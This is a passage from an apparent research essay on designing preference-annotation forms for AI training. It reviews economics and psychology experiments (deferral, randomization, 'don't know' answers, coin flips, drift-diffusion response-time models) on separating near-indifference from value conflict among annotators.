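Whether annotators notice an improvement also depends on how else the two replies differ. A corrected typo is easier to miss when one reply gives a prognosis and the other describes comfort than when the replies are otherwise identical. An annotator could pass the check against A and still overlook the improvement in the comparison with B, and this is more likely for the prognosis pair than for the paraphrase pair. The test would then indicate conflict wherever two texts are dissimilar. Highlighting the improvement should reduce this problem,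 but it may suggest which answer the experimenter wants.

With a bonus that annotators do notice, the expected results are:

| The annotator's state | A+ against A | A+ against B | B+ against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | A+ wins | A+ wins | B+ wins |
| Value conflict, weights unsettled | A+ wins | About even | About even |
| Inattention | Even | Even | Even |
| Clear preference for A | A+ wins | A+ wins | A wins |

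Pooling the answers of two firmly opposed groups also produces the pattern in the second row, so developers have to analyze each person's answers separately. Missing information is harder to rule out, because someone who does not know whether the patient wants the truth may respond to a small bonus just as weakly as someone who knows and is torn.

### Paying to postpone

Danan also proposed that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers to postpone the choice. To test for this preference, Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited people for two sessions and offered them choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Participants could commit in the first session or leave the choice for later. An indifferent person might also postpone if it were free, so the researchers checked whether people still postponed when committing immediately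 earned them a little extra.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) concluded in *Are preferences complete?* that preferences were significantly incomplete. An earlier version, *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), found some incompleteness in two thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory.

The extra payment rules out exact indifference, but it doesn't show why people wait. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) lists several other explanations for such results, including unstable preferences, a liking for flexibility and the cost of learning. The cost of learning is a particular concern with annotators. Someone who could look up the correct dose of a drug before the second session would have good reason to pay to wait, even if none of their values conflicted.

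In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues required one group to choose among real goods and let another defer the choice at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. A model with incomplete preferences also explained that group's choices and deferrals better than standard rational choice did. This suggests that people would rather not have made some forced choices, and that those choices are less reliable than the rest.

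Psychologists had linked deferral to conflict earlier. *Choice under Conflict* (1992), by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, found that people were more likely to put off a purchase when a second good option was added, but not when the second option was plainly inferior. Tversky and Shafir described a one-day sale to participants. When the shop offered only a popular Sony CD player at a low price, 34% said they would wait. When it also offered a better Aiwa at a higher but still attractive price, 46% would wait, and the rest split evenly between the two players. When the second player was plainly inferior, 24% would wait.

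The study did not include a pair of nearly identical players, which is the comparison needed here. Ravi Dhar's *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997) found more deferral when options were close in overall attractiveness, which suggests that such a pair might also have led people to wait. The egg replies are as close in overall attractiveness as the replies to the dying patient. A free option to skip a comparison could therefore attract both indifferent and conflicted annotators, and skipping would need to carry a cost to tell them apart.

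### Leaving the choice to chance

Coin flips let people express indecision without a second session. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls. The mix was known in one urn and unknown but fixed in the other. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour. The chance of winning from the known urn changed by five percentage points from one choice to the next. Participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then picked one for them.

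This is in effect a small-improvement test repeated down a list. If a person is exactly indifferent when the known urn offers a 45% chance, she should prefer the known urn at 50%. Anyone with a single estimate of the unknown urn should therefore use the random device at most once, but about half of the participants used it several times.

Thick indifference could explain that result if people did not care about five percentage points. Cettolin and Riedl tested this by replacing the unknown urn with a sure payment, and hardly anyone then used the random device more than once. This is good evidence that repeated indecision is not just a failure to notice or care about small improvements. But participants were unsure about a fact, the mix of balls in an urn. The button's label also calls for caution, because many people who said they were indifferent did not behave as if they were.

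In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of €20 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver offered €5 has a reason to take the money and a reason to refuse unfair treatment, so the choice involves values. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, asked 96 receivers to accept or reject each offer they might get. The receivers then chose a probability of accepting each offer. Last, they stated whether they would pay up to €2 to have that probability, instead of their accept-or-reject answer, decide one randomly selected offer.

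Most receivers (83 of 96) chose to randomize on at least two offers. For the selected offer, 31 of the 47 who had randomized were willing to pay to randomize, compared with 4 of the 49 who had not. The median amount was €0.80 for those who had chosen an acceptance probability between 40% and 60%, €0.20 for probabilities from 10% to 30%, and €0.10 for those from 70% to 90%.

Under expected utility and several of its rivals, nobody should pay at all, because a mixture of two options can never be better than both. Ong and Qiu explain the payments with a cautious rule: the receiver evaluates each option on each value and judges it by the worse result. In the prognosis pair, if the weaker reply on each value scores 0, the blunt reply scores (3, 0) on honesty and kindness and the comforting one scores (0, 3), so the worse result is 0 for both. A coin flip between them has an expected score of 1.5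 on each value, compared with only 0.05 for the egg replies. An annotator who followed this rule would therefore gain thirty times as much from the coin flip in the prognosis pair as in the egg pair, while one who added up the two scores would gain nothing from it in either.

Willingness to pay could therefore separate the two states, but the experiment does not show that it does. Ong and Qiu compared receivers who randomized with receivers who did not, but did not compare a near-indifferent choice with a conflicted one that had the same acceptance rate. The group with the highest median payment also had only ten people. Refusing the coin flip would not be evidence against conflict, since an annotator may think it wrong to decide by chance what a dying patient hears.

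Economists also disagree about how to read the payments. According to Halevy and colleagues, a 2019 version of Cettolin and Riedl's study treated unwillingness to pay for mixing as the sign of incomplete preferences. Ong and Qiu treat willingness to pay as that sign. They differ on whether a person with complete preferences could like mixtures for their own sake. If she could, she would pay for one, so refusing to pay would indicate incomplete preferences. If she couldn't, paying would indicate them. The second reading is more useful for separating near-indifference from value conflict, because an indifferent person would also refuse to pay. Whether the person's preferences are complete matters less here, since someone who pays to hedge between money and fairness evidently cares about both.

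### Three reasons to randomize

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to separate indifference, hedging and incompleteness. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars, and could split the bet between the shapes in any proportion. For each shape, they also stated what known chance of winning the prize was as good to them as betting on that shape. They could answer with a range. If the chance on offer fell within it, a fair coin decided whether they got the bet or that chance.

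Someone who thinks either shape equally likely to be larger will answer 50% for both bets, and may then split because she is indifferent. Suppose she answers "45% to 55%" for both instead. At the top of that range, she would rather flip a coin between the left bet and a 55% chance of the prize than take the 55% chance, and likewise for the right bet. Hedging can explain a taste for such mixtures if her preferences are convex, which means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of them is too. An even mixture of her two coin flips should then be at least as good to her as a 55% chance. But exactly one of the two bets wins, so the mixture wins with probability (50% + 55%)/2 = 52.5%, which is worse than 55% for anyone who wants the prize. Her answers therefore can't come from preferences that are both complete and convex, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to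 incompleteness.

Participants split their bets in 63% of rounds. Of these rounds, 32% fitted indifference, 38% fitted hedging and 30% fitted neither. The 30% is a lower bound on incompleteness, since people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that happen to fit indifference or hedging.

For annotation, it matters whether a measure still differs when the choice shares are the same, and one comparison in the experiment comes close to testing this. Participants saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with practically the same areas. With squares they only had to compare the length of a side, while with rectangles they had to weigh width against height. They bet on the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. Yet they gave 50% for both bets in half of the rounds with squares and in only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave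 a range for at least one bet in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% of those with rectangles. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore looked alike in the bets but differed in how people described what the bets were worth to them. Unlike honesty and kindness, though, width and height combine into an area with a correct answer.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, gives a reason to be careful with any mixing that costs nothing. Adeney recruited 900 people and kept 676 after exclusions. In the first part, participants chose between two lotteries, in most versions by setting a slider to any mixture of them. In the second part, they chose in the same way between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Participants who truly wanted their mixture should then have put all the weight on it. If the slider had only recorded a noisy preference for one lottery, the weights should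 have leaned the same way again.

In the main version, about half of the first-part answers were mixtures. Only 15% of the usable pairs of answers fitted a real preference for the mixture, fewer than the 18% that random slider settings would produce. About 76% fitted noisy choice, compared with 60% to 69% expected by chance. Telling participants that their own mixtures would reappear raised the share that fitted a real preference to 24%. Participants could also skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture, and they skipped about 9% of first-part questions. Adeney treats skipping as a sign of uncertain preferences, and considers the 9% a lower bound on how often they occurred because people tend to prefer answering.

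In *Measuring decision confidence*, Arts, Ong and Qiu found correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 between the probabilities people chose and their confidence in the decision. This fits the idea that a slider mostly records how far someone leans toward one option. If so, a slider set to the middle adds little information to an even split in choices, and annotators could leave it there for both the egg replies and the replies to the dying patient.

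The noise may still be meaningful despite Adeney's result. In one of the noisy-choice models Adeney discusses, a person draws a different utility function each time she decides. The annotator in the worked example does this when her weight on honesty drifts, and her choices on the prognosis pair look random even though a strong value supports each of them. A free slider will record the same lean whether her choices vary for that reason or from simple error. A noticeable bonus, added first to one reply and then to the other, would move her choices by different amounts depending on the cause.

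## Letting people answer "equal" or "I cannot rank these"

Wang doubts that annotators can separate near-indifference from value conflict by choosing between "equal" and "I cannot rank these" buttons, although adding the buttons would be the simplest approach. The second button is useful only if the people pressing it can tell incommensurability apart from indifference and plain uncertainty. Wang thinks this takes rigorous conceptual work that can hardly be scaled up to a whole population. Leaving the job to a small group of experts would create another problem, because a few specialists do not represent everyone's values.

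The worry about vocabulary is well founded, since even researchers mix up the terms. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses Chang's word "parity" for options whose difference is too small to produce a preference, but Chang introduced it for vastly different options, like Mozart and Michelangelo.

But Wang also holds that people can tell hard choices apart from equal options and from clear preferences. So the objection is about whether people can report these differences on a form, and they might manage it if the form avoids philosophers' terms. Separating near-indifference from value conflict also requires less from annotators than drawing Wang's distinction. They need to notice whether each reply has much or little in its favor, but they don't have to decide whether a ranking exists.

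### Equal gambles and unrankable gambles

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tested a similar distinction with money. They asked 639 people, recruited online, to compare gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. In each comparison, they could rank either gamble above the other, or answer "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" or "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

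If experimenters pay people with the gambles they choose, they have to decide what someone gets after answering "I don't know". If they pick a gamble at random, people can give that answer to get a random choice. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would estimate their preferences from their answers and use them to choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm used rankings and "exactly the same" answers but ignored "don't know" answers. Participants without a ranking therefore had a reason to say so, because a guess could lead the algorithm to choose badly for them. Participants learned little about how the algorithm worked, and Nielsen and Rigotti can't rule out that some tried to manipulate it. But they got similar answers with two very different algorithms.

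About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, and those who did gave that answer in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons. Overall, participants answered "don't know" in 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other, and "exactly the same" in 4.5% with each.

Participants used the two answers differently. When the experiment paired a reference gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two gambles the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". Gambles that people could not rank against a reference gamble were also, on average, farther from it than gambles they ranked the same. If we plot each gamble as a point, with its two payoffs in dollars as coordinates, the average distance from the first reference gamble was 4.72 for gambles ranked the same and 6.32 for those people could not rank. For the second reference gamble, the distances were 5.96 and 9.20.

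Distance matters because a change in belief can shift the relative value of two gambles more when their payoffs are further apart. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-third chance of a verb and cares only about the average payoff. The first reference gamble pays $9 without a verb and $11 with one, so it is worth $9.67 to her. A gamble paying $8 and $13 is also worth $9.67, and one paying $14 and $2 is worth $10. All three are close in value, but the second gamble's payoffs differ from the reference's by only $1 and $2, while the third's differ by $5 and $9. If she raises her estimate to 40%, the second gamble becomes 20 cents better than the reference, and the third goes from 33 cents better to 60 cents worse. The close pair resembles the two replies about eggs, and the distant pair resembles the two replies to the dying patient.

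So people tended to report equality where little separated the gambles and "don't know" where large differences roughly cancelled. This is encouraging, but the pairs behind these averages were not matched on choice share. The averages also mix different people, since most participants never used "don't know".

Wang also worried that people would confuse incommensurability with uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants whether they were sure of their estimate of the chance that the word of the day was a verb, and 47% were not. Of those, 43% had used "don't know", compared with 36% of those who were sure. Among new participants who learned the exact probability, 37% still used "don't know". Uncertainty about the probability therefore explains little of the use of "don't know", and Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of that use to people's unsettled attitudes to risk.

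The same answer did reflect missing information in a treatment with 200 other people, where symbols replaced some of the payoffs. Each symbol stood for an undisclosed amount between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | Ranked one higher | Same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
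| Two pairs with long formulas | 39–46% | 6–11% | 48–51% |

In the first two rows, the unknown amount is the same on both sides and cannot affect the ranking, and almost nobody answered "don't know". In the last two rows, it can affect the ranking, and "don't know" became common. About 76% of people in this treatment used the answer at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti see this as evidence that people report incompleteness when they should. It also partly supports Wang, because people could tell "equal" from "don't know", but they used the same button whether a number was missing or they were unsure how much risk they wanted to take, so the answers don't show which reason applied.

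When someone doesn't answer "don't know", that is weak evidence that she has a settled preference. Participants also made all the comparisons with only the two rankings available, and 14% of the time they contradicted a strict ranking they had given when all four answers were available. These reversals were more common on comparisons that other people more often found unrankable (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles). Nielsen and Rigotti call the incompleteness they measured "in some sense" sophisticated, because a person has to recognize that she doesn't know her preference. An annotator may confidently pick one reply without noticing that she could as easily have picked the other.

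How often people say they cannot rank two options also depends on what happens after they say so. Nielsen and Rigotti describe experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of participants showed indecision when the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". In a 2015 experiment, 87% of participants marked choices as unsure, but they still had to say at what point they would switch from one option to the other. Developers therefore shouldn't expect the 2% to 3% found with the gambles to carry over to annotation.

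Choosing between gambles also lacks much of what makes the prognosis pair difficult. Both payoffs are in dollars, and they affect only the person choosing. An annotator has no common unit for honesty and kindness, and she is judging on behalf of a patient she will never meet. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that preferences would be incomplete more often if the options had several dimensions. That seems plausible, but people could also be less likely to report incompleteness on moral questions, since some may feel that they ought to have an answer.

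### Selecting both, or putting off the choice

People can also reveal the difference without naming it. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let participants select several options at once. An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), describes the design. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Each of the 282 participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked.

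At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random for each person. Someone who had ticked everything on it got a random item. Someone who had ticked only some of the items could take any one of those and keep all of her cash, but lost money if she switched to an item she had not ticked. Ticking two equally good items was therefore safe, but ticking every item when one was worse risked getting that one. Half of the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which carried a small cost if that menu was drawn.

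How these answers separate equality from incomparability depends on how people choose. Gerasimou considers two rules for people with incomplete preferences:

- **Dominant choice.** The person chooses only when some option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise puts off the choice. Offered just A and B, she ticks both if they are equal and puts off the choice if she cannot compare them.
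- **Undominated choice.** The person ticks every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Offered just A and B, she ticks both in either case. The difference appears only on larger menus, where she always ticks or rejects equal options together but, as in Eliaz and Ok's method, may tick only one of two incomparable ones.

The separation is less reliable under undominated choice, because the same ticks could also come from someone who is never indifferent but cannot compare A with B.

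About 55% of participants fitted one of the models well. Ordinary utility maximization best described 33%, and one of the two rules for incomplete preferences best described 22%. The preferences recovered for the second group often contained both equal and incomparable pairs. Some people evidently distinguish the two in their choices without anyone explaining the difference to them.

This answers part of Wang's objection, but the method would be hard to apply to annotation. Each fit used 50 decisions by one person about the same six options, and 45% of people still fitted none of the models well. An annotator who sees a pair of replies once and ticks both could be following either rule. Gift cards also have little to do with value conflict. Someone who cannot rank gift cards for a coffee shop and a bookshop against gift cards for a supermarket and a restaurant is probably closer to the tourist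 choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona than to Sartre's student.

People who had to choose ticked every option on 8.5% of menus, compared with 6.9% for people who could also put off the choice. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that some people who cannot compare the options will mark them all as acceptable if the form gives them no better way to answer. A form with a "tie" button and no way to report a conflict will therefore probably record some conflicts as ties.

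In the deferral experiments by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the goods were five headsets with similar prices and different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. In one experiment, deferral cost £1, and participants could try out the headsets before their final choice. In another, it cost 50p and gave participants no new information. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of people who could defer did so at least once.

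In the first version, people could defer just to learn more. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, caused by limited information, from "assertive" incompleteness, caused by unresolved value conflicts. They acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. An annotator's "not now" is therefore as ambiguous as "don't know", unless the form includes a question about what she is waiting for.

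They nevertheless recommend that surveys offer an "I don't know" option and let people return to the question later. Nielsen and Rigotti's results also support offering more answers. With only the two rankings available, 4.0% of choices were part of a circular ranking, in which a person prefers one gamble to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. With all four answers available, the figure was 1.7% for strict preferences, or 3.3% if circular rankings that include an "exactly the same" answer also count.

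How often someone uses such an option depends partly on the person. Participants who deferred in the headset experiments scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire, and women were more likely than men to use "don't know" in the gamble experiment. If one annotator reports twice as many conflicts as another, the cause may be temperament. It is safer to compare the same annotator's answers across different kinds of pairs.

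### What a coin-flip button records

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants learned each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. In the first study, 62 people judged 15 pairs of patients and could answer "flip a coin". Another 60 judged the same pairs but had to choose a patient.

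The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. Analysts commonly drop such answers or count each as half a vote for each side. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether either method reproduces the forced choices. For each pair of patients, they counted the votes for the one most people favoured.

| Votes counted | For the majority patient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coin option, flips dropped | 581 of 655 | 89% |
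| Coin option, flips halved | 718.5 of 930 | 77% |
| Forced choice | 751 of 900 | 83% |

Both methods failed the statistical test, since dropping the coin-flip answers overstated the majority and splitting them evenly between the two patients understated it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who asked for a coin flip would have picked the majority patient about 71% of the time under a forced choice. Many of them seem to have leaned towards one patient but preferred not to act on it. Counting each tie as half a win, as some analysts of Arena votes do, would remove that leaning from the data.

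The coin-flip answers also contained information that the forced choices did not. On two of the questions, the forced group split 43 to 17. In the other group, 25 people asked for a coin on one of these questions and 9 on the other. On two further questions, the forced group split 54 to 6, while 35 people asked for a coin on one and 8 on the other. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, so an explicit option can distinguish between questions with identical choice shares, as a useful measure must. But the counts do not show whether people asked for a coin because they saw the patients as alike or because they felt torn.

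McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out by fitting five rules to individual answers in a second, larger study. Each rule gives a score to choosing A, choosing B and flipping the coin. The chance of an answer is

P(answer) = exp(S(answer)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)) + exp(S(coin))]

Here, u(A) is the total value of patient A to the participant, uₙ(A) is the part that comes from feature n, and d is the size of the gap between u(A) and u(B). The threshold λ differs from person to person. The score for B is the score for A with the patients swapped. The last column covers the 106 people who had the coin option and used it at least once.

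| Rule | The person flips when | S(A) | S(coin) | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The options are close in value | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 29 |
| Max-δ | The options are far apart in value | u(A) − u(B) | 2d − λ | 11 |
| Min-U | Both options are poor | u(A) | λ | 8 |
| Max-U | Both options are good | u(A) | 2 min(u(A), u(B)) − λ | 22 |
| Dom | Neither option wins on every feature | Smallest uₙ(A) − uₙ(B) | λ | 0 |

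A neural network was the best fit for another 30 people, and simpler baselines for the remaining 6. Min-δ, which treats a coin flip as near-indifference, did best of the five rules but was the best fit for only 27% of people. Dom, the only rule about conflict, was nobody's best fit. McElfresh and colleagues also fitted the rules to 132 people who had no coin option, assuming they might have wanted one, and Dom was the best fit for 2 of them.

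This is disappointing, because Dom is the only one of the five that separates the two running examples. With equal weights on honesty and kindness, both pairs have a value gap of zero, so Min-δ and Max-δ predict the same answers for both. Min-U and Max-U depend only on how good the replies are overall. Under Dom with λ = 0, choosing either egg reply scores −0.1 and choosing either reply to the dying patient scores −3. Dom then predicts a 36% chance of a coin flip for the eggs and 91% for the patient.

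Dom's poor fit is only weak evidence against value conflict, though, because Dom is a crude rule that scores each option by its worst feature alone. Most people would presumably have little trouble choosing a 25-year-old with two children over a 70-year-old with none, even if the younger patient had one more drink a week. But Dom with λ = 0 gives the coin a higher score than either patient, because neither is better on every feature. Flanigan and Si's rule would compare the total evidence on each side and predict a clear choice. McElfresh and colleagues describe Dom as just one example of a possible conflict rule, and they fitted each person's rule to only 20 answers.

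A request for a coin flip is also ambiguous. People may ask for one because the two patients seem equally deserving, because one is younger and the other has children who depend on her, or because they see a difference but think it unfair to use it. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they could. Those who flipped seem to have thought that one drink a week is no reason to let someone die. That isn't a conflict between values in the usual sense, and the lopsided forced choices suggest it isn't simple indifference either.

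Others may want to avoid responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral decisions did not want to "play god" and preferred that someone or something else decide. That reluctance may be unrelated to how the options compare, since a person could be sure which patient should get the kidney and still not want to make the decision.

An annotator who is badly torn over the prognosis pair may also refuse on principle to let a coin decide. The button would then miss the case it was meant to find, while recording other people's fairness judgments and reluctance.

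### Wording the options

The evidence favours asking annotators directly, in everyday words, with a separate answer for each state that developers want to tell apart. A form for comparing two replies could offer:

- "Reply A is better."
- "Reply B is better."
- "They are about as good as each other, and it hardly matters which one is used."
- "Each is much better than the other in some important way, and I can't say which is better overall."
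- "I would need more information to judge."
- "I would rather not be the one to decide this."

The third answer includes how little depends on the choice because someone who is torn could also pick "equal" or "tie" alone. The fourth describes a value conflict without using the word "incommensurable". The tourist choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona might hesitate between these two answers, but she can pick by how much the choice matters to her, which is what developers need to know. Choosing the fifth answer should open a box where people can say what information is missing. "Both replies are unacceptable" belongs in a separate question, since people can often rank two bad replies.

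Two follow-up questions would recover information that these answers leave out. Annotators who choose one of the last four answers could say which reply they would send if they had to send one, which would record a leaning like the one in the kidney study. Annotators who prefer A or B could say whether the other reply is much better in some important way. Without this second question, someone who chose the blunt reply after a painful trade-off would look the same in the data as someone who saw no case for the comforting one.

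Developers should pay the same for every answer and vary the order of the options, as Nielsen and Rigotti did. Developers should also tell people that a guess is less useful than an honest "I can't say", which is true only if developers treat the two differently.

This wording needs a pilot before anyone relies on it. Some pairs should contain two identical replies. Nearly everyone should choose the third answer for these, and 93% is a reasonable benchmark. Other pairs should leave out a fact the annotator needs, such as the dose of a drug. The rest should include pairs like the egg replies and the replies to the dying patient, selected so that annotators forced to choose split about evenly on each kind. If annotators report a conflict as often for the eggs as for the patient, Wang is right about those annotators, and developers should remove the fourth answer.

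## Response time

How long annotators take to answer may reveal something about their state of mind. Annotation software can easily record response times, and several machine-learning papers use them to estimate how strongly people prefer the reply they chose, treating a slow answer as a sign of a weak preference. But an annotator may also be slow because there are strong reasons for each reply, as with the dying patient. Under the standard model of choice and response time, a torn annotator can be slower than an indifferent one, faster, or equally fast.

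### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice as noisy evidence that builds up until there is enough of it to decide. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978 in a theory of memory, and researchers have since applied it to choices about food, money and advertisements. For a comparison of two replies, it works as follows:

1. The annotator reads both replies. This adds to the recorded time, but no evidence builds up yet.
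2. A running total of evidence starts at zero. In each short interval dt it changes by v·dt plus random noise with variance dt. The drift v is positive if she prefers A and negative if she prefers B, and it is further from zero the stronger her preference.
3. She chooses A when the total reaches +a, or B when it reaches −a. A larger a means that she is more cautious, because she waits for more evidence.

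*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which brought the model into this area of machine learning, gives the two formulas that matter here:

P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The mean time therefore approaches (a/v) × av = a² as v approaches zero.

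| Drift v | Caution a | Choice share of A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

The formula for choices is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av, so we can estimate only the product of drift (v) and caution (a) from choices alone. An annotator with v = 1 and a = 1 chooses A as often as one with v = 0.5 and a = 2, but the second takes four times as long.

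If caution stays the same, a stronger preference always means a faster choice, which is why researchers treat slow choices as signs of weak preferences. Response time is most useful when preferences are strong. Annotators with drifts of 2 and 4 both choose A nearly always, so telling them apart by their choices would take a great many comparisons, but the first takes twice as long to choose. The 2024 paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. How quickly a customer skips a product might show how much they dislike it, which the skip alone doesn't. The paper found that response times added little when preferences were weak.

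For small v, the mean response time is about a²(1 − a²v²/3), which barely changes near v = 0. With a = 1, raising the drift v from 0 to 0.1 moves the choice share from 50% to 55% but shortens the mean time by only 0.3%. So at an even split, response time gives almost no information about a small, steady preference. It can reflect how cautious the annotator was, or whether her drift pointed in opposite directions on different occasions.

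### What time can show at an even split

The following hypothetical cases illustrate what the formulas allow. In all of them the annotator chooses each reply half the time.

| The annotator's state | Drift | Caution | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Value conflict that raises caution | 0 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.27 |
| Value conflict in which the dominant value switches | +2 or −2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
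| Value conflict that does both | +2 or −2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An annotator who demands twice as much evidence because a dying patient is involved takes four times as long to decide as she does about the eggs. But if honesty clearly dominates for her on some days and kindness on others, she has a strong preference on any given day and answers about twice as fast as someone who is indifferent.

The worked example for the small-improvement test had a switch of this kind, since the annotator's weight on honesty changed between occasions. If her drift equals the net advantage in that example and a = 1, her mean time is about 0.64 for the replies to the patient and 1.00 for the replies about eggs. It would then be correct on each occasion to read slow choices as weak preferences. But a quick answer wouldn't show that she finds the pair easy to settle, because she may quickly choose the other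 reply tomorrow.

When conflict both raises caution and makes the dominant value switch, the two effects on the mean response time can cancel. In the last case in the table, the mean is within 0.1% of the indifferent annotator's, though the standard deviation is 0.50 instead of 0.82. In principle, the distribution of times contains information that the mean does not, but using it would require many answers from one person on one pair and a model that is accurate in detail.

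Conflict could also speed up a choice by adding noise. If someone's attention jumps between honesty and kindness while deciding, the evidence may swing more widely. Doubling the size of the random swings has the same effect as halving the boundary, so with zero drift and a = 1, the mean time would fall to 0.25.

A developer who knew an annotator's usual caution from her other answers could partly tell indifference from conflict. If her choices split evenly, a mean time well below a² would suggest a switching drift or extra noise, and a mean time well above it would suggest that this pair made her more cautious. But a mean time close to a² would fit either indifference or a conflict whose effects on response time cancel out.

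### How conflict affects speed

Neuroscientists have studied whether conflict makes people more cautious, though they often use "conflict" to mean something other than a conflict between values. *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes an influential theory by Frank and colleagues, in which a choice between two nearly equivalent options is "high conflict" and a choice between very different ones is "low conflict". On this theory, the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, slows decisions when the options are close. People usually take longer over high-conflict choices. When the researchers stimulated the nucleus electrically, people made those choices faster, and the share of wrong choices did not change.

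According to *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics under conflict* (2025), past studies that fitted the standard drift-diffusion model linked conflict to a higher boundary, which makes choices slower and more accurate. But conflict in this theory depends on how close two options are overall, so both the egg replies and the replies to the dying patient would count as high conflict. Evidence that people slow down on close choices therefore does not predict which pair should take longer.

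*Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* comes closer to value conflict. Participants, some of them with depression, decided whether to accept offers that combined a reward with something unpleasant. The researchers expected people to need more evidence when the reward and the unpleasantness were similar in value. They also expected activity in the subthalamic nucleus to raise the decision boundary more on these offers, but they did not find this interaction in either group. Their measure of conflict also mixes indifference with value conflict, since a small reward with a mild annoyance can be as evenly balanced as a large reward with something awful.

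There is a theoretical reason to expect people to think longer about the dying patient. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, summarise an account from Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) in which a person gradually learns which option is better and incurs a constant penalty for every moment she waits. Thinking is then worthwhile only while it might improve the choice by more than the penalty. An annotator who sees at once that two replies about eggs barely differ should click on one without thinking further. She has more to gain from thinking about the patient, because picking the wrong reply could matter a great deal. This account therefore suggests that an indifferent annotator can respond quickly if she recognises her indifference early.

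But other research finds that people choose quickly between two options they value highly. In two studies reported in *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (2025), choices were faster when the options differed more in value (coefficients of −0.22 and −0.23) and when their total value was higher (−0.14 and −0.17). *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (2026) also found both effects in two studies, but *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance during patch-leaving versus value-guided decisions* found no significant effect of total value.

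*Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* offers a reason for the speed-up. When two options are both good, taking the slightly worse one loses little, and a quick choice avoids deadlock. This describes near-indifference between good options fairly well, but not the prognosis pair, where each reply gives up something important.

It is less clear why people decide faster when the options are more valuable. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, list three explanations: high value may make information easier to process, reduce caution or increase noise. These predict different effects on accuracy, so they reanalysed data from 40 earlier studies. They found no consistent effect on accuracy, apart from effects caused by low-level features of the stimuli. A developer who sees a fast choice therefore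 can't tell from this research whether the annotator was careless or found the choice easier.

The speed-up also depends on the task. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (2019) had people choose the best item on half of the trials and the worst on the other half. In earlier studies, people always looked for the best item, so items with higher reward also fit the goal better. The researchers concluded that fit with the goal was what made choices faster.

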